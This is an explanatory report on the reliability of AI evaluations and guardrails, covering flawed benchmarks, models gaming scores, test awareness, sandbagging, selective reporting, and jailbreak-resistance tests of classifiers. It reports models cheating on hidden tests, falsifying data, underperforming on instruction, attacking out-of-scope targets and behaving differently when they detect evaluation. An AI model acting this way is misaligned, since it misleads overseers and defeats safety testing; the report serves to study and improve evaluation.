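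Benchmark designers often don't justify the inference from a score to the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced a relevant benchmark. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark was valid, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

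These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which probably include many of the tests they use to make safety decisions.

Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Suppose a model scores 80% on a 200-question test. The 95% margin of error is

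1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.055

or 5.5 percentage points either way. If a company's cutoff were 84%, it would record the model as below the cutoff, although the model's success rate on questions of this kind could plausibly be as high as 85.5%.

### When the best models all score the same

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close together that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each one they took the gap between the best score and the fifth-best, and divided it by the standard error of the difference, which is roughly the gap that chance alone would produce. Calling the result R, they calculated

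saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to chance. The researchers class an index of 0.7 or more as high or very high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated chance variation. Their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, so they used the square root of the number of questions to keep the largest from dominating. For example, if the best model scores 92% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 88%, the test's saturation index is about 0.84 (high) when it is treated as having 20 questions, but about 0.03 (low) when all 400 are counted. When they used the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed little. The study is therefore better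 evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Part of the size effect comes from the formula, because chance variation shrinks as questions are added. The age effect was modest and not statistically significant. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old.

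Saturation can be good news if a valid test shows that models have mastered a useful task. A saturated test of a dangerous ability can still show that the ability is present, but not how much stronger it is in a new model. A developer needs to know this when its framework has a second, higher threshold. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so that test can't measure how much stronger a successor is.

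### Faulty questions and memorised answers

OpenAI tracks coding ability as part of its Preparedness Framework, and for a time it reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. A model receives a problem description and the existing code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. Three engineers checked each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

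The people who screened the problems in SWE-bench Verified missed many flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. The most common flaw was a test that required details missing from the problem description. For example, one problem's tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

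About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are flawed. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The true number may be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the problems that o3 solved reliably.

The second defect was contamination, meaning that models had been trained on test material. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe models from three companies (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for knowledge of the benchmark. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, it recalled from the software's release notes a detail that the hidden tests required but the task description didn't mention.

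Faulty tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. If the faults have the larger effect, a developer may underestimate its model and leave out a safeguard. It may instead restrict a model that is less capable than its score suggests if memorised answers have the larger effect. OpenAI did not estimate how many points memorised answers had added.

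OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, whose 731 public tasks were meant to be longer and more realistic. Frontier models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents working under human supervision classified 200 tasks as broken, while software engineers classified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

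An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Much of the difference from OpenAI's higher estimates may arise because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests accepted incomplete fixes. These tasks made up 4.1% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. Without them, OpenAI's two estimates fall to about 23% and 25%.

If the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks is right, only 482 are sound, so a model with a pass rate of 80.3%, or 587 tasks, must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lax tests, lucky guesses, memory or copying could explain these passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

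Experts who write original questions make mistakes too. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems, with support from OpenAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI disclosed in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

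Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reported that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models broadly intact. That is reassuring for a customer choosing between models, but less so for anyone who relies on a fixed threshold, since correcting the answer key could alone push a model over it.

### Dangers that standard benchmarks leave out

Even a test with no faulty questions provides no evidence about abilities it doesn't cover. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks with 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies that the EU's Code of Practice treats as relevant to systemic risk. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the questions, after checking its labels against those of human experts on a sample of 597.

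| Capability in the Code of Practice | Questions found |
|---|---|
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |

By contrast, more than 100,000 questions were about a model's tendency to present false information as fact. Most of these were ordinary knowledge questions, which the study included because a wrong answer counts as false information.

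The choice of benchmarks makes the zeros less surprising. All six consist of questions with set answers, and a multiple-choice answer can't show whether a model would evade its overseers while working as an agent. Prandi and colleagues also excluded coding benchmarks, which are relevant to both hacking and AI research, and didn't look at developers' own tests of dangerous capabilities.

The small counts are also uncertain. If only 17 of the 194,955 questions concern weapons of mass destruction, a sample of 597 would probably contain none, so the comparison with human experts gives almost no information about how well Gemini recognises such questions.

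The study does show that a company can't assess loss of control by reporting its scores on standard question-and-answer benchmarks. The Code defines this risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). Researchers who test for it have to put an agent in a situation where it could resist or escape control. Developers run such tests, but the evidence is still scattered and unevenly evaluated, according to a review from October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026).

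### One model, two scores, one day

A score also depends on the harness, the software around the model during a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which an AI agent has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games by exploring them without instructions. Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that GPT-6 Astra had two scores on ARC-AGI-3 on 3 September 2026, 62.7% and, with a custom adapter, 99.9%.

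The lower score came from a standard harness that works with any company's model and lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The higher one came from an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, which let Astra reuse earlier work. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark.

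The harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning setting did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning set to "none". That was 34 points higher than its score in the standard harness at maximum reasoning. TNW also corrected a comparison it had published between Astra's 99.9% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement was still very large, but smaller than the published figures suggested.

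ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for a specific danger, and none of the laws and company policies described so far sets a threshold on it. If a rule had imposed extra duties at a score of 80%, Astra's two scores from the same day would have fallen on either side of the threshold. OpenAI could have truthfully reported either one if the rule named only the benchmark.

The standard harness is better for comparing companies or tracking progress over time. The higher score is more relevant to a decision about safeguards, because it shows what the model can do with existing software, and a serious attacker would look for good software too. A workable rule would fix the harness, budget and number of attempts for comparisons, and require the developer to disclose the best result it has obtained by any method.

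### From a high score to the laboratory bench

Biology benchmarks measure what a model can answer, but the harm depends on what a person can do with those answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

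For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that researchers commonly use to carry genes. Nobody told them which methods or materials to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. Leading models were already outperforming experts on biology benchmarks, which would also have suggested a larger benefit.

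In the recorded conversations, the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave them wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task, which may partly explain the gap. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows manual technique better than text does. Another possible reason for the gap is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer.

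The main result is very uncertain because only nine people succeeded. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few people finishing, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

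Other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after the fact because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, this estimate and the intermediate steps are a good reason not to treat the main result, 5.2% against 6.6%, as proof that AI gave no help.

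The trial also ended a year before OpenAI released Astra. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case, since later models and better tools could give novices more help. But they also made the task easier than a real attack by sparing participants the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

### What the proposed remedies repair

Private test sets make it harder for models to learn the answers in training. They work best when the questions are original, because a model can train on public software projects even if the test built from them is hidden. Private tests can still contain mistakes, as FrontierMath shows, and fewer outsiders can find those mistakes when the questions are secret. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private tests saturate more slowly than public ones, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to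 settle the question.

Item-level data (a record of which questions each model got right) helps auditors find faulty questions. They can start with questions that strong models keep failing, as OpenAI did, but they should also sample questions that models pass, because checking only the failures would miss tests that are too lax.

The same data allow more precise comparisons. Suppose one model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly and another answers 168. If they differ on only 12 questions and the second model wins 10 of those, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. If they differ on 40 questions and the second model wins 24, the figure is about a quarter. A reader who sees only the two totals can't tell these cases apart. Publishing every item would spoil a private test and could spread hazardous information, so for dangerous subjects a developer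 might have to show the data only to an auditor or regulator.

Error bars show whether a difference between scores could be due to chance, and they help designers decide how large a test needs to be. A test needs about 700 questions to distinguish scores of 80% and 84% with 95% confidence from the totals alone. But error bars reflect only chance, so if a third of the questions are broken, a larger test will give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

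Replacing benchmark questions regularly helps with saturation and contamination, since new questions can be harder and won't be in older training data. But it makes scores from different years difficult to compare, unless testers run the old and new versions on the same models for a while. Any threshold tied to the old version would also need adjusting. New question sets are often small, which makes scores less precise. OpenAI's replacement for part of its exploit testing had 20 items, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points.

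Human trials most directly address the gap between a benchmark score and actual harm, but they are slow and expensive. With a success rate of 6.6% in the internet group, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. Few developers could repeat that for every model, and newer models might be released before the results were ready. It would be more practical to use benchmarks as a cheap first screen and run a trial when a model scores high, keeping the stronger safeguards in place until the results arrive.

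## When the model or its developer distorts the test

A test with sound questions can still give a misleading result if the model or its developer interferes with it. A model may exploit the scoring, which makes its score too high. It may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which can hide or exaggerate a danger. A developer may publish only the results, model versions or settings that suit it.

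### Cheating on the score

In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol sometimes extracted information about a task's hidden tests or its expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same harness, and the time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

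| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

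Counting cheating as failure can make the score too low, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if no shortcut had been available. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. When a company is assessing hacking ability, the cheating is itself evidence of that ability, since exploiting a bug in a test environment is a form of hacking.

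METR still judged that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Because its own measurement had failed, it had to rely on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

Estimates of how often models cheat also vary with the test. Gray Swan, an AI security company, recorded score-gaming rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. But *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on a benchmark Goodhart Labs is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. If a rule capped cheating at 5%, both models would pass Gray Swan's test and fail Goodhart Labs's.

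### Recognising the test

Peralice also added a sentence to one task telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single trap designed to tempt the model, and calls the findings very tentative. If they hold up, anyone who tests Fable 5.2 in an obviously artificial setting will underestimate how often it cheats.

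Researchers usually look for test awareness in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that a model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 2% of test runs at the start of an experimental training run and 20.6% by the end. Rates for newer models are higher. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, Apollo found such mentions in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting, and in 50.6% of Astra's samples at the maximum setting. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is better evidence of an increase than the comparison with the 2025 figures, which come from different tests.

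In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its real tendencies, because Astra often mentioned being tested and Apollo had little time to test it.

Other companies' models show the same trend. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than its earlier models had. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), the finding came from a laboratory called Neo Research, and the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

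A model can notice a test without changing its behaviour, so researchers also need to measure the effect of noticing. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested. The model then became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, according to a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. This suggests that ordinary tests slightly understated the danger. Anthropic's alternative explanation is that asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would also ask this with real users.

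An OpenAI study from November found an error in the opposite direction. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings, then compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test than in the records, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

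The models' success depended most on the purpose they inferred for the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. The study matched tests to real cases only approximately, and its sample of six models is small. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that test awareness always makes a model look safer.

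The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar difficulty with Astra. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when it wasn't told whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when it was told more explicitly that it couldn't. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know whether this affected its actions. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the test overstated the danger. But other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside their limits, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation offers little protection.

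### Failing on purpose

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is the most worrying way for a model to respond to a test of dangerous abilities, because a low score can lead the developer to leave out safeguards. When researchers instructed Astra to underperform, it did so without being detected. This is evidence that Astra can sandbag undetected, but not that it would do so unprompted.

Reading a model's chain of thought is becoming a weaker check for sandbagging as models get better at controlling what they write there. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 complied 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra also wrote very short or empty reasoning more often. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside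 ordinary text about something else, so undetected sandbagging may be limited to tasks that Astra can do without writing out its reasoning.

Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model's awareness of being tested is "significant, and not always verbalized". If a later model mentions tests less often, its developer will have to find out whether the model notices them less often or just writes about them less.

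### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can distort results by running many tests and publishing only the best one. A well-documented case is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models by these votes, but developers could test models privately and withhold the scores they disliked. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants there in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

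Suppose all 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating would then be about 20 points above the true value on average, purely by luck.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the size of this effect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes arrive. The company added that any developer could test variants privately. Several of the study's authors disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had models on the site.

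Fresh votes remove the luck, as LMArena says, but only if people are voting on the same model. Meta's ranking came from an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had "optimized for conversationality" and that differed from the public one, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). On LMArena, the released version ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

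Rules announced by LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, already limited the public ranking to models that outsiders could use. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out stricter rules. A developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena also marks pre-release scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

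But developers can still test several variants in private, and Arena shares those results only with them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit private variants to perhaps three at a time. Arena has therefore dealt with the swapping of models, but developers can still pick their best-scoring variant.

This case involves a chat ranking, not a safety test, so it doesn't show that developers select their safety results. But they could do so in the same way, by reporting the lowest score instead of the highest. If a model's true ability is exactly at a danger cutoff, each run has an even chance of scoring below it. After five runs, the developer has a 97% chance of at least one reassuring score.

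### Why stakes make the distortions worse

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, use a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant that divides the effect into four forms:

- **Regressional:** picking the highest score also picks good luck, as with the best of Meta's 27 variants.
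- **Extremal:** a link between score and ability holds for ordinary models but breaks down for exceptional ones.
- **Causal:** a developer raises the score, for example by training on the test's format, without improving the ability behind it.
- **Adversarial:** somebody with a different goal manipulates the measure.

Ulurmak and Kurban caution that a suspicious score alone doesn't reveal which form is at work.

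Commercial stakes encourage all three distortions. If high scores bring customers, developers have more reason to train on tasks like those in the test, and more to lose by publishing bad results. Training that rewards the score also rewards any exploit that raises it, and gives models more practice at recognising tests. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that this test uses fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain is weak evidence about rankings based on visitors' votes.

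Esposito and Zhang's model puts the loss into a formula. A question's power to separate models is

φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − z)

where φ is largest when the question's difficulty matches the leading models' capability, and z, between 0 and 1, measures how far developers or models have learned to anticipate the question. At z = 0.8, only a fifth of its power remains.

The law often creates the opposite incentive. A high capability score can bring heavier duties under the EU's AI Act, so a provider may benefit from a low one. When customers and regulators look at the same test, these incentives partly offset each other, because a company can't easily advertise a model as excellent at coding while telling officials that it codes badly. Tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons have no such offset, because no company advertises that ability.

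### How medicine and car regulation cope

Regulation by test can still work despite Goodhart's law. Regulators approve drugs based on trials that the manufacturers usually run themselves. But since 2007 American law has required companies to register most drug trials publicly around the time they start, including the main outcome they will measure. If a company hides a bad result, the register still lists the trial, so others can see that the result is missing. Regulators can also inspect trial sites and reanalyse the data. None of the four frontier AI laws requires developers to register evaluations in advance.

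Volkswagen's emissions fraud is a closer parallel to test awareness. In 2015 the company admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Independent researchers at West Virginia University had helped to expose this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The threat of punishment had not prevented the fraud, for which Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, 2,800 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

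The comparison with Volkswagen supports tougher rules on selective reporting, because people choose to report selectively and penalties can deter them. It is less useful for test awareness, because Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it. A fine can push a developer to look for test awareness and disclose it, but can't make it technically easier to fix.

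### What outside testers can and cannot correct

Much safety testing still takes place inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Outsiders with full access could prevent most selective reporting by choosing the version, the settings and the number of runs, and by committing in advance to publish every result. They can also look for cheating in the records of each attempt and show how much it affects the score, as METR did.

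Current arrangements fall short of this. OpenAI gave METR the final Sol model, its full chain of thought and a version without guardrails, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. Apollo had only three days to test Astra.

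Test awareness is harder to correct, even with full access. One approach is to make tests more like real work. OpenAI had Astra and Sol continue 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol, but it mentioned being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although awareness that Astra didn't mention might. Outsiders can't easily repeat the exercise because they don't have a company's internal records.

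OpenAI also uses AI agents with large computing budgets to search for misbehaviour. Infobae reported that these agents found models that had used other people's credentials and fabricated records. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, such searches can prove that a behaviour is possible, but the results depend on the agents' access and resources and don't show how common it is in real use.

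METR was somewhat reassured because Sol's cheating was obvious and OpenAI had detected and reported other misconduct, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether a model behaves better or only hides its misbehaviour better, and a conventional pre-release evaluation doesn't give them that access.

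## How guardrails on hosted models work and how well they hold

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, every request and answer passes through software it controls. The developer can use several guardrails in sequence, so a request that gets past one may still be blocked by the next. It can also tighten them quickly, which it can no longer do once it has published the model's weights.

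### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks a hosted chatbot how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. An input classifier scores the request before the main model answers. If the score is above a threshold, the system refuses or sends the request to a weaker model. This stops openly harmful requests early, but the score is based on the request alone, before there is an answer to check.

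If the request passes, the main model may still decline, because its developer rewarded refusals during post-training. Refusal training needs no extra software, but its effect depends heavily on how users describe themselves. Tech Against Terrorism, a research group in London, tested 134 models with 627 requests that a terrorist planning an attack might make. According to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026), the models gave a usable response just under 2% of the time when the user claimed to be a terrorist, and 16.9% of the time when the user claimed to be a safety researcher.

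The group's main finding was that 132 of the 134 models gave some useful help. That may sound worse than it is, because if one usable answer was enough to fail, a model that answered only 1% of the requests would fail 99.8% of the time. The group also wants governments to back benchmarks like its own. The gap between the two kinds of user is more informative than the main finding.

While the main model writes its answer, an output classifier checks the text in batches and can cut it off partway. Newer classifiers check the answer together with the request, because some harmful answers look harmless on their own. These classifiers can still miss a harmful task that a user has split across many conversations.

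Account monitoring is meant to catch that. The developer looks for patterns across a user's requests and can close the account, but this review often happens afterwards, when the user may already have the answers. Monitoring also requires records, so Anthropic decided to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. It later announced a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable 5.1 model with no data retention, which leaves Anthropic little to search afterwards.

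Identity checks determine which of these layers a user faces. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names: Claude Fable 5, which had strong filters, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, for a small number of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity. When Fable 5's filters caught a risky question about hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passed it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Identity checks let a developer give a virologist help that it doesn't give everyone. But a check can't show what a verified person will do with an answer, or who is using a stolen login.

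### What Anthropic's classifier tests found

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed measurements of how well classifiers work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's first system. The researchers wrote a set of rules about permitted and forbidden content, called a "constitution", and used it to generate training examples for two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the successor, reports that the first system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

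The successor saves money by working in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple formula that adds up the main model's internal signals using learned weights. The main model computes those signals anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. In one of the paper's examples, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion. If the probe's score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, the system calls in a separate classifier and combines the two:

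final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The two work well together because they tend to make different mistakes.

To test the defences, Anthropic ran a bounty programme in which people tried to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it extracted answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

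| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two-stage version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

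Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. The one serious attack took 30 hours to find, and nobody found an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions in that much detail.

The reduction in computation is large and convincing. If the older design added 23% to the computation, the new one would add less than 1%. The evidence for better protection is weaker. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates the new design's improvement, because the older design in the table already refused only 0.073%.

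Everyone who wrote the paper works at Anthropic, although they disclose unfavourable results. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a field, against the two-stage version without the probe, but the testers needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested the probe alone on about 7,000 exchanges recorded from earlier attacks, and about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a new defence, so the bounty results are better evidence of how a determined attacker would fare.

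### How long experts need to get through

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) often reports how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* recorded a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart. Xander Davies, who leads an AISI red team, said the time required rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). Every system tested was still vulnerable, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

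Protection was uneven even within a single model. Davies said his team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse from one model, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers had concentrated their defences on the dangers they feared most. More capable models weren't much harder to break, since capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. So a regulator can't infer how good a model's guardrails are from its benchmark scores.

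AISI took about ten hours to get past the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The targets differed, so the lower figure doesn't show that safeguards had become worse. AISI's publications list includes a more worrying result from February, an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the work, the hours an expert needs are a poor measure of protection.

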